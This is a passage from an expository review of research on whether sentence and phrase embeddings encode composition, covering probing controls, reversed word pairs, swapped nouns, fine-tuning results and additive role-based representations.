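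The probe receives the sentence vector and codes for one noun and one verb, and predicts whether the noun is the verb's agent. The codes are arbitrary, so the probe must learn from examples how each word shows up in a sentence vector. To make this feasible, Ettinger and colleagues tested only 14 nouns and verbs. All the nouns refer to people and can be either agent or patient, so "the student helped the professor" is as plausible as the reverse.

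Each task had 4,000 training items and 1,000 test items. For semantic roles, the noun–verb combinations in the test never occurred as questions in training, so memorising phrases like "professor helped" would not improve the probe's score. Ettinger and colleagues also replaced the sentence vectors with random ones. The probe could then beat chance only if the question alone predicted the answer, for instance because the professor was usually the one helping, but it scored at chance.

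The table shows the results as percentages. The denoising autoencoder is an LSTM trained to reconstruct a sentence from a corrupted copy, and InferSent is a bidirectional LSTM trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Sentence vector | Are both words present? | Is the noun before the verb? | Is the noun the agent? | Is the verb negated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word2vec | 97.1 | 55.0 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
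| Denoising autoencoder | 79.8 | 92.9 | 63.7 | 99.0 |
| Skip-Thought, forward | 88.1 | 93.2 | 62.3 | 96.6 |
| Skip-Thought, both directions | 79.4 | 88.7 | 63.2 | 74.7 |
| InferSent | 70.1 | 86.4 | 50.1 | 97.2 |

The standard error is about 1.6 points for a score near 50%, so the baseline is at chance on roles and negation but a little above it on order. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the order result to a slight bias from always asking about a noun and a verb. Word content still reveals much less about order here than in ordinary text, where averaged vectors had reached 70% on word order in experiments by Adi and colleagues. That earlier result was one reason Ettinger and colleagues generated their sentences.

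InferSent beats the baseline by 31 points on word order but doesn't beat it on roles. Lost words cannot explain the failure on roles, because the probe also has to find the noun and the verb to answer the order question, which it usually answered correctly. InferSent's embeddings seem either to lack information about how order combines with the passive and with relative clauses, or to encode it in a way that a small probe can't extract. The other encoders do somewhat better on roles, at 62% to 64%, but a rule that works for a few of the sentence types could produce those scores. A large gap over the baseline on word order is therefore weak evidence that an encoder represents who did what to whom.

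### Negation and the next verb

In the negation task, every sentence contains two verbs and one negation, as in "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping". The probe predicts whether a given verb is negated. Adverbs such as "actually" separate "not" from its verb, but they also appear before the other verb, so an adverb's presence does not indicate which verb is negated. The test sentences use adverbs that did not appear in the probe's training data.

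Three of the four encoders scored above 96%, but Ettinger and colleagues suspect they used a simpler strategy than composition, linking the negation to the next verb regardless of how many adverbs come between them. That rule is always right when "not" belongs to the verb that follows it. It would fail on "no student who is sleeping is helping the professor", where the next verb after "no" is "sleeping" but the negated verb is "helping".

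The two-directional Skip-Thought model scored only 74.7%. Half of its vector comes from processing the sentence backwards, where the verb comes before the negation, so that half can't simply pick out the next verb after the negation. Ettinger and colleagues offer this as one explanation. The other is that each direction has only 1,200 dimensions, compared with 2,400 for the forward model. Neither explanation seems complete, because InferSent also processes sentences in both directions and has the same total size, yet it scored 97.2%. A more direct test would use sentences in which the next verb after the negation is the wrong one.

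### Entailment pairs with the same words

Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, applied the same control to entailment. Given two sentences, a classifier decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On a standard dataset that crowd workers wrote from image captions, InferSent scored 84.8% and a classifier on averaged GloVe vectors scored 54.0%.

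Dasgupta and colleagues then tested both on about 44,000 pairs of comparisons. In the examples below, the first sentence is always "the woman is more cheerful than the man".

| Type | Second sentence if it follows | Second sentence if it contradicts | Averaged GloVe | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | The woman is more cheerful than the man | The man is more cheerful than the woman | 50.0 | 50.4 |
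| More and less | The man is less cheerful than the woman | The woman is less cheerful than the man | 30.2 | 50.4 |
| Not | The man is not more cheerful than the woman | The woman is not more cheerful than the man | 49.0 | 45.2 |

In each row, the two possible second sentences contain the same words, so a classifier on averaged vectors can get at most half of the answers right. It can score lower because it can also answer "neither", which is always wrong here. It scored below 50% on the "more" and "less" pairs, where InferSent led by 20 points but did not clearly exceed 50%. The right comparison is therefore with the 50% limit, since a particular baseline may score below it.

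*Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) reports that researchers often take any score above a bag of words as proof that a model encodes relations between words. Dasgupta and colleagues reject this inference because averaging also loses some information about the words themselves. Their results give a second reason to reject it, since InferSent's 31-point lead on the standard dataset did not carry over to sentences where only word order could help.

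InferSent's errors suggest that it had instead learned shortcuts that work well on its training data. It labelled most of the same-word pairs as entailments, and in the standard dataset, only 8.5% of the 1,000 pairs with the greatest word overlap are contradictions. It also tended to call pairs contradictory when they differed by "less" or "not", whatever the order. In that dataset, 61% of pairs containing words with opposite meanings and 58% of pairs containing a negation are contradictions.

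InferSent's score of 45.2% on the "not" pairs is below the limit for a different reason. It labeled true contradictions as entailments more often than it did true entailments, so it was responding to word order, but in the wrong direction. One possible cause, which Dasgupta and colleagues call suggestive, is that InferSent treats a changed word order as evidence against entailment, which is correct for the same-word pairs but wrong for the "not" pairs.

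When Dasgupta and colleagues retrained InferSent from scratch with 40,000 comparisons added to the standard data, it got nearly all the new comparisons right and did no worse on the standard test. The architecture could therefore represent the distinction, but the original training data had hardly required it to. However, the comparisons follow a few fixed patterns, so learning them may not help with other sentences.

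### Swapped nouns in ordinary sentences

In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters* (2022), Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald edited ordinary sentences instead of generating them. They trained probes on 864 subjects and 864 objects from annotated text to tell from a noun's vector which role it had. They then swapped the nouns in new sentences to get pairs like "the chef chopped the onion" and "the onion chopped the chef".

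In the later layers of BERT and GPT-2, the probes classified most nouns correctly in both versions. In the early layers, they relied mostly on the word itself, so they labeled a noun that is usually an object as an object even when it was the subject. This difference was not visible in average accuracy on ordinary text, where the probes did well at every layer because most nouns are in their usual roles.

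The later layers might only have recorded how early a noun comes in the sentence. To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues shuffled the words so that none moved more than two places, which roughly preserves early and late positions. Probes trained and tested on the shuffled sentences were close to chance for nouns in unusual roles. Rough position alone therefore does not explain the original result. A rule like "the noun just before the verb is the subject" still could, because the shuffling also breaks up sequences such as "chef chopped".

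The early-layer failures are also ambiguous, because the probes were trained on ordinary sentences and could have relied on each word's typical role even if the vectors also contained word order. Ettinger and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing the training data as well as the test data.

In *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, Scivetti and Schneider (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish phrases like "day to day" and "face to face", which have a meaning of their own, from lookalikes such as "sticking plastic to plastic". No noun appeared in both the training and test sets. A probe on the noun's GloVe vector scored about 68%, well above chance, because these phrases favour certain nouns, such as units of time and parts of the body. Probes on BERT's vector for "to" exceeded 90% by the fifth layer.

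Scivetti and Schneider then gave the trained probes altered phrases, such as "to room room" and "room room to" in place of "room to room". Probes on the first three layers often classified these as genuine examples of the construction. Probes on later layers mostly rejected them, with the best results at layer 9. A sum of word vectors would be the same for every ordering, so the later vectors must reflect word order. But the probes could only label a phrase as the construction or a lookalike, and "to room room" is neither. The later vectors may mark it as ungrammatical without encoding anything specific to the construction.

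### Invented words

Another approach keeps the grammar but removes the words' meanings. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in English test sentences with invented words that had the right endings, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They used probes trained on normal sentences to reconstruct grammatical trees from the vectors of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. If the probes relied only on grammar, the invented words should have made no difference.

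One probe predicts which words are directly linked in the tree. Its share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across the three models. BERT kept much of its advantage, leading a baseline of fastText vectors combined with position information by 20.4 points. The other probe predicts how many links separate each pair of words. Here, one baseline ignores the words and guesses the usual tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53%, and RoBERTa's by 77%. GPT-2 did slightly worse than linking each word to its neighbour.

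Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about how much grammar the models have learned. The probes may have learned to rely on meaning because they were trained on normal sentences. A fairer test would also train them on invented words, but there were too few. The models may also process invented words poorly, since an unfamiliar string usually breaks into fragments that rarely occur together. Papadimitriou and colleagues preferred swapping real nouns partly because invented words are so unlike a model's training data.

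### Role swaps and paraphrases in larger models

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares each of 94 sentences, such as "the lawyer saved the author", with two variants. The first, "the author saved the lawyer", swaps the nouns, which changes the meaning but keeps the same words. The second, "the author was saved by the lawyer", is a passive paraphrase with the same meaning as the original. The models tested were BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion).

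In all four models, similarity between sentence vectors followed grammatical form rather than who did what to whom, whereas human ratings of the same sentences did reflect these roles. Summed embeddings would also place the role-swapped sentence closer to the original than the passive, because swapping the roles leaves the sum unchanged, while the passive adds "was" and "by". On this measure, the models resemble the baseline more than they resemble people.

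Sentence vectors could encode roles even when paraphrases have low similarity, because overall similarity depends on the whole vector and roles could occupy a small part of it. Denning and colleagues looked for such a part and found little evidence of one in the hidden units. Some attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the others, did robustly capture roles regardless of sentence form. The models can therefore extract roles, but this has little effect on the vector for the whole sentence.

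In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) examines what happens when a question makes a fact in the context relevant. For a context such as "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David.", Zhou distinguishes the content of each fact from its place in the list. By definition, swapping Bob and David changes the content, reordering the sentences changes the places, and a passive paraphrase changes neither.

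The experiments measured how a model's internal state shifts when the question moves from the first fact to the second. In Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the shift kept nearly the same direction when Zhou used new names but nearly reversed when Zhou swapped the two facts. The cosine between the shifts for the two orders was between −0.82 and −0.93, where −1 would be an exact reversal. The context contained the same words in both orders, so a sum of their embeddings could not produce this reversal.

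Zhou also compared questions such as "Whom does Alice love?" and "Who loves Bob?". The position of the fact and the role in question together accounted for 65% to 82% of the variance in the states, while the person named accounted for none. Adding the average difference between the states for the two kinds of question to a state made the model answer with the other person in the fact in 34% to 65% of cases. Random changes of the same size did so in at most 1.7%. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the model uses the information. But Zhou tested these edits on active sentences, where the person who loves is also mentioned first. Repeating them with passives would show whether the states represent the role or only the position.

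In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) took 16 models and measured how different each model's vectors were for every pair of sentences, then correlated these differences between models. The correlation was 0.47 when both models received the original sentences, 0.44 when one received paraphrases instead, and 0.22 when one received scrambled sentences.

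If the vectors were sums of static word vectors, scrambling would change nothing and paraphrasing would weaken the match. The first layer is close to this: scrambled sentences match nearly as well as the originals and better than the paraphrases. In later layers, the paraphrases match better than the scrambled sentences. Part of the drop for scrambled sentences may come from feeding a model unnatural text. In a separate test, agreement between two models was lower on shuffled lists of words than on natural sentences, even though both models received the same lists.

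Swapping subjects and objects, as in "the president advised the doctor", hardly affected the correlation. A model could distinguish the two versions perfectly and still get this result, because Wu and Khosla compared each altered sentence with all the other sentences but not with its own original. The altered sentence is still about a president and a doctor, so it remains closer to some sentences than to others for the same reasons as before.

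Changes to negation had a much larger effect, reducing the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. But some of them also replaced words, such as "nobody" with "a person", so the comparison does not isolate composition. The effect grew through the middle layers, which suggests that the word changes were not the only cause.

### The cost of artificial sentences

In their 2016 proposal, Ettinger and colleagues defended using implausible sentences, like the one about the turquoise giraffe, because people can understand them and an encoder is unlikely to have memorised such phrases in training. This is a good argument when an encoder succeeds, but when it fails, the strangeness of the sentence could also explain the failure, as the experiments with invented and scrambled words show.

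Much of that drawback is avoidable. If both nouns refer to people, as in the sentences about lawyers and authors, the two orders are about equally plausible and the words stay fixed. The tests still lack variety. The 2018 generated sentences have at most one relative clause, and the probes cover 14 words. InferSent's near-perfect score after retraining on comparisons shows how well a model can do on a narrow set of patterns.

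Training a probe on one kind of sentence and testing it on many others can help separate word content from learned composition. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, fitted a linear probe to grammatical and ungrammatical examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on 67 types of grammatical contrast across 25 models. The probe clearly beat one trained on shuffled labels for 9 of the types in the smallest model and for 63 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

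Many of these contrasts change a word, as in "these dogs like to jump" and "these dogs likes to jump", so a bag-of-words baseline may score above chance. Li and Kim relied on other controls. They trained and tested probes on the token just before the error, where both sentences are still grammatical, and these probes did no better than noise. They also trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, to keep the probes from using probability as a cue. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points.

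Artificial and ordinary sentences are most useful together, because a high score on ordinary sentences may come from the words, and an encoder may do poorly on artificial ones because they are strange. An encoder that does well on ordinary text but fails on swapped sentences with equally plausible nouns has probably relied on word content. If it handles the swaps but fails on passives and relative clauses, it is more likely using a rule about word order.

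## Phrase similarity with and without shared words

Another test for composition compares phrase vectors with people's judgments. Researchers ask people how closely related the two phrases in each pair are, then check whether the pairs with high ratings also have similar vectors. But phrases that share words usually have related meanings, and shared words make vectors similar even if the encoder has not combined the words. The vectors may therefore agree with people's ratings because of the shared words alone.

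Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, measured how much of this agreement remains in transformers when shared words can't contribute to it. They used two-word phrases, whose words are easiest to control.

### Five models and five phrase vectors

The models were BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), XLNet and XLM-RoBERTa (a multilingual version of RoBERTa). A transformer produces a vector for each token but not for a whole phrase, so Yu and Ettinger tried five candidate phrase vectors at every layer.

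| Phrase vector | How to get it |
|---|---|
| Phrase average | Average the vectors of the phrase's tokens |
| Input average | Average the vectors of all tokens in the input |
| Head word | Take the vector of the phrase's last word, such as "service" in "public service" |
| Summary token | Take the vector of a special token that often stands for the whole input |
| Separator token | Take the vector of a special token that marks where a text ends |

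The two averages resemble the summed-embedding baseline, but they use vectors that depend on context, so they can reflect word order.

The ratings came from BiRD, a dataset that Asaadi, Mohammad and Kiritchenko built for studying composition (*Big BiRD*, 2019). They showed 427 annotators four pairs at a time and asked which pair was the most related and which was the least. From these choices they calculated a score between 0 and 1 for each of 3,345 pairs. "Average person" scores 0.724 with "ordinary citizen", 0.518 with "person average" and 0.255 with "country". In 1,718 of the pairs, the second item is a single word, as in the last example. For each layer and type of phrase vector, Yu and Ettinger correlated the pairs' cosine similarities with the human scores.

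They also trained a probe, a neural network with one hidden layer, to tell from two phrase vectors whether the phrases are paraphrases. The probe might detect information that cosine similarity misses. The paraphrases came from a large database called PPDB, and the negative examples used random phrases from the same database. For instance, "are crucial" is a paraphrase of "is absolutely vital" but not of "are exacerbating". There were 13,050 pairs, a quarter of them for testing.

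Yu and Ettinger then repeated each test with the number of shared words held constant. They kept only the 410 BiRD pairs that have the same two words in opposite order, such as "law school" and "school law". PPDB has too few reversed pairs to train a probe, and most of them would probably not be paraphrases, so Yu and Ettinger instead selected 11,770 pairs with exactly 50% word overlap. Two-word phrases in these pairs share one word. For example, "communication infrastructure" is paired with "telecommunications infrastructure" as a paraphrase and with "data infrastructure" as a non-paraphrase. Each phrase appears in equal numbers of paraphrase and non-paraphrase pairs, so the probe can't learn to associate a phrase with one answer.

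### Scores before and after the control

*Analyzing and Improving Compositionality in Neural Language Models* (Yu, 2021) gives each model's best result across all layers and phrase vectors when the input is the phrase alone. The BiRD columns show correlations, and the PPDB columns show accuracy in per cent, where chance is 50% on the controlled pairs.

| Model | BiRD, all pairs | BiRD, reversed pairs | PPDB, all pairs | PPDB, 50% overlap |
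|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.565 | 0.201 | 95.1 | 64.4 |
| RoBERTa | 0.562 | 0.222 | 94.6 | 60.1 |
| DistilBERT | 0.606 | 0.228 | 95.3 | 63.5 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.471 | 0.044 | 92.8 | 58.3 |
| XLNet | 0.568 | 0.070 | 94.2 | 63.1 |

Even before the control, the transformers did no better than a sum of static word vectors. On the 3,159 BiRD pairs for which they had all the word vectors, Asaadi and colleagues had scored 0.564 by adding GloVe vectors and 0.601 by adding fastText vectors. The comparison is inexact because the pairs differ slightly and the vectors come from different training texts. If anything, it favours the transformers, since each of their scores is the best of up to 65 combinations of layer and phrase vector.

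On the full BiRD data, the two averages gave the strongest correlations in every model. In all models except DistilBERT, these correlations peaked at the first layer and then declined, sharply in RoBERTa and XLNet but only a little in BERT. The head word and the separator token gave weaker correlations. The summary token started low and improved quickly over the first layers, which is consistent with it collecting information from the phrase's words.

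On the reversed pairs, many of the correlations were close to zero, and the averages lost their advantage. The best results came from later layers, with the summary token in DistilBERT and RoBERTa and the phrase average in RoBERTa. Yu and Ettinger suggest that DistilBERT's summary token may contain some compositional information, because its correlation on the full data also rises through the last layer.

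With 410 pairs, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.05, and the best of 65 attempts could easily exceed 0.1 by chance. The peaks of 0.04 for XLM-RoBERTa and 0.07 for XLNet are therefore no evidence of composition. The peaks of about 0.2 for the other three models are probably real, but they account for only about 4% of the variation in the ratings.

A two-word input is unusual for these models, so Yu and Ettinger also put the phrases into sentences from Wikipedia. They searched for a sentence containing the first phrase of a pair and substituted the second phrase in the same position. This raised the correlations on reversed pairs overall. In XLM-RoBERTa's final layers, the correlation for the phrase average rose from zero to the highest of any model, but was still below 0.3. Accuracy on the controlled paraphrase pairs hardly improved. The substitution can produce odd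 sentences, since "school law" rarely fits where "law school" was. Yu and Ettinger accept this because a poor fit should, if anything, help a model tell the phrases apart.

### Reversed pairs and the sum of two words

Addition ignores word order, so the summed-embedding baseline gives both phrases in a reversed pair the same vector, and all 410 pairs get a cosine similarity of exactly 1. People, however, rate "law school" and "school law" at 0.382 and "adult female" and "female adult" at 0.812. The correlation between the baseline's similarities and these ratings is undefined, because its formula divides by the standard deviation of the similarities, which is zero.

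This makes reversed pairs the phrase-level counterpart of balanced sentence tasks. If an encoder gives some reversed pairs a lower cosine than others, it must have processed word order. A correlation of zero shows that the effect of order on the cosine doesn't match the effect that people perceive, but the encoder's vectors may still depend on order in ways unrelated to meaning.

The argument also depends on using the cosine without training. The sum for "law school" differs from the sum for "adult female", so a regressor trained on sums could learn which kinds of words can be swapped without changing the meaning much. For example, "adult" and "female" can each be a noun or an adjective, which may be why either order works. Similarly, an encoder whose vectors happened to change less when such words were swapped would correlate somewhat with the ratings without representing what either phrase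 means.

### How much of the fall is due to shared words

Part of BERT's fall from 0.565 to 0.201 occurs because people's ratings of reversed pairs vary little, so the fall does not directly measure what shared words contributed. When ratings vary less, the same amount of prediction error produces a lower correlation. Asaadi and colleagues report a standard deviation of only 0.118 for reversed pairs, while their figures for the various sources of pairs imply about 0.195 for the whole dataset. The ratings of reversed pairs are also high, with a mean of 0.669, compared with 0.640 for synonyms taken from a dictionary-like database.

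A standard formula gives the size of this effect. If the correlation in the full data is r and the standard deviation of the ratings shrinks by a factor u, the expected correlation is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here u is 0.118 / 0.195 = 0.61, so BERT's 0.565 would drop to about 0.38 even if its vectors tracked the ratings of reversed pairs as well as they track the rest. This accounts for half of the observed drop. The narrow range explains less of the drop for XLNet, where the expected value is 0.39 and the observed value is 0.07. The formula assumes that ratings and similarities have the same underlying relationship in both sets, which is only roughly true. The drop is still larger than the formula predicts in all five models, but the raw difference between the two columns exaggerates the role of shared words.

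The reversed phrases are also an unusual sample. Asaadi and colleagues required both orders to be noun phrases that occur more than 30 times in Wikipedia. This excludes nonsense, but also most English phrases, because nobody uses their reversals. Of the 410 pairs, 330 consist of two nouns and 80 of an adjective and a noun, so the test covers no verbs. The annotators judged relatedness, which is broader than similarity of meaning. A surgeon and a scalpel are closely related but not alike, and two phrases about law and schools may be rated as somewhat related because they share a topic, even if one refers to a place and the other to a set of rules.

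The paraphrase test has a different weakness. When two phrases share one word, the similarity of the other two words can be enough to tell whether the phrases are paraphrases. "Telecommunications" is close to "communication" in meaning, so a probe on summed embeddings could in principle label "telecommunications infrastructure" correctly without any composition. With nearly 3,000 test pairs, accuracies of 58% to 64% are clearly above chance, but they may come from this kind of word similarity.

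For the same reason, low accuracy on these pairs doesn't necessarily mean that composition is missing. If word similarity would often be enough to classify them, the probe has failed to use even that. Apart from changing word overlap, the control also made the negative examples harder by making them closer in topic. A random phrase is usually about something else, whereas "data infrastructure" is on nearly the same topic as "communication infrastructure". This probably explains some of the drop from 95%.

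### Choosing the right sense of a verb

Yu and Ettinger added a small test from the psychologist Walter Kintsch, in which a noun determines the sense of a verb. The vector for "horse ran" should be closer to "gallop" than to "dissolve", and the reverse should hold for "color ran". The test has four such sets, which give 16 combinations of phrase and word.

The models did well overall, and the averages were again among the best phrase vectors. But a sum of static vectors could also do well, because "horse" on its own is closer to "gallop" than to "dissolve". The results across models and layers resembled those on the uncontrolled data, so Yu and Ettinger suspected that the models relied more on the individual words than on composition. They had too few items to apply a control.

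The head word's vector is more informative here because the head word is "ran" in both phrases, so its two vectors can differ only through context. BERT and DistilBERT distinguished the senses well with this vector, so the noun must have affected it, which can't happen with a static vector. But mixing a little of "horse" into "ran" would be enough to produce this result, because it would make the vector more like "gallop" without selecting a sense of the verb.

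Yu tried a similar test with whole sentences, using only the summary token. The vector for "the student washed the table" should be closer to "the table was clean" than to "the student was clean". Both candidates contain a noun from the original sentence, so the test is harder to solve by counting shared words. But the results again followed the pattern of the uncontrolled tests, and Yu suspects that some unidentified cue reveals the answer.

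### Fine-tuning and built-in structure

To test whether the models compose phrases better after training on a task that requires it, Yu and Ettinger (2021), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, fine-tuned the same five models (trained them further on a specific task) and repeated the phrase tests. One task was PAWS-QQP, in which the model decides whether two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases. It has 11,988 training pairs. The other was the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 215,154 phrases of various lengths, labeled for sentiment on a five-point scale.

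The table shows the best correlation on reversed pairs before and after fine-tuning, from Yu's thesis.

| Model | Before | After PAWS-QQP | After sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.201 | 0.204 | 0.359 |
| RoBERTa | 0.222 | 0.147 | 0.139 |
| DistilBERT | 0.228 | 0.258 | 0.245 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.044 | 0.166 | 0.228 |
| XLNet | 0.070 | 0.062 | 0.196 |

PAWS-QQP seems the more promising task because counting shared words helps little with it. The models learned the task, with accuracies from 80% for BERT to 91% for XLM-RoBERTa, but their phrase vectors mostly didn't improve and got worse at many layers.

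Yu and Ettinger found a possible explanation in how the dataset was made. Many of its sentence pairs come from swapping words, which tends to preserve the meaning only when the swap covers a short distance. A linear classifier given only how far the first swapped word had moved, relative to sentence length, reached 71.3%. That score is weak evidence on its own, since most pairs are non-paraphrases and always answering "no" would also do well, but the fine-tuned models also tended to answer "no" when the distance was large. Fine-tuning on PAWS-QQP also left BERT's vectors largely unchanged, which suggests that the task didn't require much new processing.

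Sentiment training helped more. BERT reached the highest correlation, with an abrupt peak in its summary token at the fourth layer. To see what caused the peak, Yu and Ettinger fine-tuned BERT separately on phrases of each length from two to six words. Two-word phrases produced the strongest peak and six-word phrases the weakest, but the full mixture of lengths did better than any single length. This fits the idea that labels on phrases of many sizes teach a model something about how phrases combine. The benefit was narrow, though, and RoBERTa got worse on the reversed pairs. On the controlled paraphrase pairs, accuracy rose from 60% to 64% for RoBERTa and from 58% to 64% for XLM-RoBERTa, but the other three models hardly changed and none of the five exceeded 65%.

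Another possibility is that transformers lack a suitable architecture. Yu tested a recurrent neural network grammar, a model that builds phrase vectors step by step along the branches of a parse tree. Its best correlation was 0.283 on all pairs and −0.029 on reversed pairs. These scores can't be compared fairly with the transformers' scores, because Yu took the model's vector at the end of a whole sentence, not at the phrase. The sentence tasks of Ettinger and colleagues suit the model better, but the vector built along the tree still scored only 51.1% on whether a noun is the agent of a verb. The part of the same model that reads words in order scored 59.9%. Building the vector along a parse tree did not by itself make this role easy for a probe to find.

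### Shared words in newer models

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to sentences and more recent models. Each test item has three texts: an anchor, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shares most of the anchor's words but means something else. For example:

| Text | Example |
|---|---|
| Anchor | A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake. |
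| Paraphrase | The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon. |
| Distractor | A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake. |

A model succeeds if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Random distances would give a success rate of one third. A summed embedding would fail on this example, because the anchor and the distractor contain exactly the same words.

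The 4,752 items of this kind came from SugarCrepe++, a set of image captions in which the distractor swaps or replaces an object, an attribute or a relation. Rizwan and colleagues also made 125,000 comparisons from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements in which the distractor usually contains a different name. They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, before and after training to follow instructions, and two models trained to produce embeddings, one based on Qwen3 and one on Gemma 3.

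Shared words caused confusions at every depth. These confusions became less frequent in the later layers, especially after instruction training, but remained common on the captions even there. Averaging the token vectors generally worked better than taking the last token.

The embedding models are a partial exception. They were nearly perfect on CounterFact, where noticing a different name is enough. On the captions, they did best when the main object changed and struggled when only an attribute or a relation changed, as when a motorcycle is parked outside a building instead of inside. Training for similarity of meaning removes the effect of shared words in easy cases, but not when the meaning depends on how the words relate to one another.

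Shared words can strongly influence similarity even where a linear probe has trouble identifying the words. Rizwan and colleagues used linear probes to identify the token at each position. The probes did worst around the middle layers, which is also where similarity most often favored the distractor.

This affects tools that rely on such vectors, including BERTScore, which rates a summary by comparing its token vectors with those of a reference text. Rizwan and colleagues tested BERTScore on genuine summaries and on distractors that reused the wording without summarizing the document. BERTScore scored the distractor at least as high as the genuine summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text, did so in 20%.

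*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* looks at single words instead of phrases. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared the activity of a model's neurons at a target word in two sentences, varying both the word and its meaning:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "Bank" as a lender, twice | "Bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| Different word | A word and its synonym | Two unrelated words |

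One study tested nine models, ranging from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, on 407 nouns and verbs from a corpus in which people had marked the sense of each word. In all nine, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activity than different words with the same meaning. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosines were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

To compare models, Ait Hou and Hwa divided this difference by the full range of similarities:

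R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word and meaning − different word and meaning)

R is positive if sharing a word matters more than sharing a meaning, and it was positive at every layer of every model. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.735 in the first layer to 0.290 in the last. In LLaMA-2-13B, it started at 0.911 and reached a minimum of 0.250. In LLaMA-2-70B, it averaged 0.45 across layers.

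Ait Hou and Hwa note that R is higher in the first layer of most models than in the static input embeddings, and conclude that the effect doesn't come only from the embeddings. But the increase is small (from 0.713 to 0.735 in GPT-2), and R falls to 0.629 in the second layer. Most of the processing therefore reduces the influence of the word itself without eliminating it.

A probe can also recover meaning that has little effect on overall similarity. For 20 ambiguous nouns, a linear classifier on GPT-2's neurons identified the right sense 88.3% of the time. This result needs a word-only baseline too, since other words in the sentence, such as "loan" or "river", often reveal the sense.

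The two 2026 studies cover models with public weights and up to 70 billion parameters, but not the strongest models of that year. Neither repeats the test with reversed phrases, so they don't establish whether newer models would exceed a correlation of 0.3, which the five transformers of 2020 did not reach.

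## When a learned phrase vector is close to the sum of its words

Researchers can also look for composition by comparing an encoder's vector for a phrase with its vectors for the individual words. If the vector for "red ball" is almost the same as the sum of its vectors for "red" and "ball", one reader might conclude that the encoder has learned only to add word vectors, while another might take the result as proof that it builds phrases from words in an orderly way.

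### Rebuilding a vector and predicting a property

The sum of a phrase's word vectors can predict a property as well as the encoder's vector for the phrase does, even when the two vectors are not similar. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) found an example of this in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*. They studied 3,432 words that a language model can process either whole or in two pieces, such as "limit", which splits into "li" and "mit". They ran the whole word and each piece separately through six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then added the vectors of the pieces.

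To compare the sums with the whole-word vectors, they fitted a single rotation on some of the words, applied it to the sums for the rest, and checked whether the nearest whole-word vector was the right one. In Aya and Gemma 2, it was often the right one at every layer. In two Llama 3 models, the match was moderate at the embedding layer and almost disappeared after it.

They also trained a linear probe to tell words with one meaningful part, such as "dog", from words with several, such as "prepared". The probe scored over 80% on the summed pieces in all six models, close to its score on the whole-word vectors and well above the 56% expected from random guessing. So in Llama, the sum approximates the whole-word vector poorly, but a probe can detect this property almost as well from the sum as from that vector.

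### Two readings of a close fit

Adding word vectors is composition in a loose sense, but it ignores word order. If an encoder's phrase vectors are close to the sums of their word vectors, the encoder may have learned a simple rule that extends to phrases it wasn't trained on, or it may do no structure-sensitive computation at all. Measuring how well the sums fit can't distinguish these two possibilities, because the fit would be good in either case.

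Some sums do preserve order, however. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that language models store sentences as tensor product representations. Each word's vector f is first combined with a vector r for its role, and only then added to the others:

h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in f by every number in r. With (1, 0) for the agent and (0, 1) for the patient, this puts the agent's vector in the first half of h and the patient's in the second half. With the earlier vectors for "dog", (2, 0, 1), and "man", (1, 1, 0), and leaving out the verb, the results are:

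| Sentence | Plain sum of the nouns | Sum with roles |
|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | (3, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0) |
| Man bites dog | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 2, 0, 1) |

Both columns are additive, but only the plain sum loses who bit whom.

Zhang and McCoy approximated the vectors of sentences like "the actor will see the chef" with a sum in which each word's contribution depends on its role, followed by a linear map. The fit explained over 90% of the variance in three embedding models and over 60% in three large language models. It also held for combinations of word and role that they had left out of the fitting. A sum without roles would explain part of this variance, since much of it comes from the words themselves. And because all the sentences have the same form, the subject is always the first noun, so a word's "role" may just be its position. Still, the result means that an additive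 representation can be sensitive to word order, so one has to ask whether a word contributes the same vector in every role.

### A small remainder

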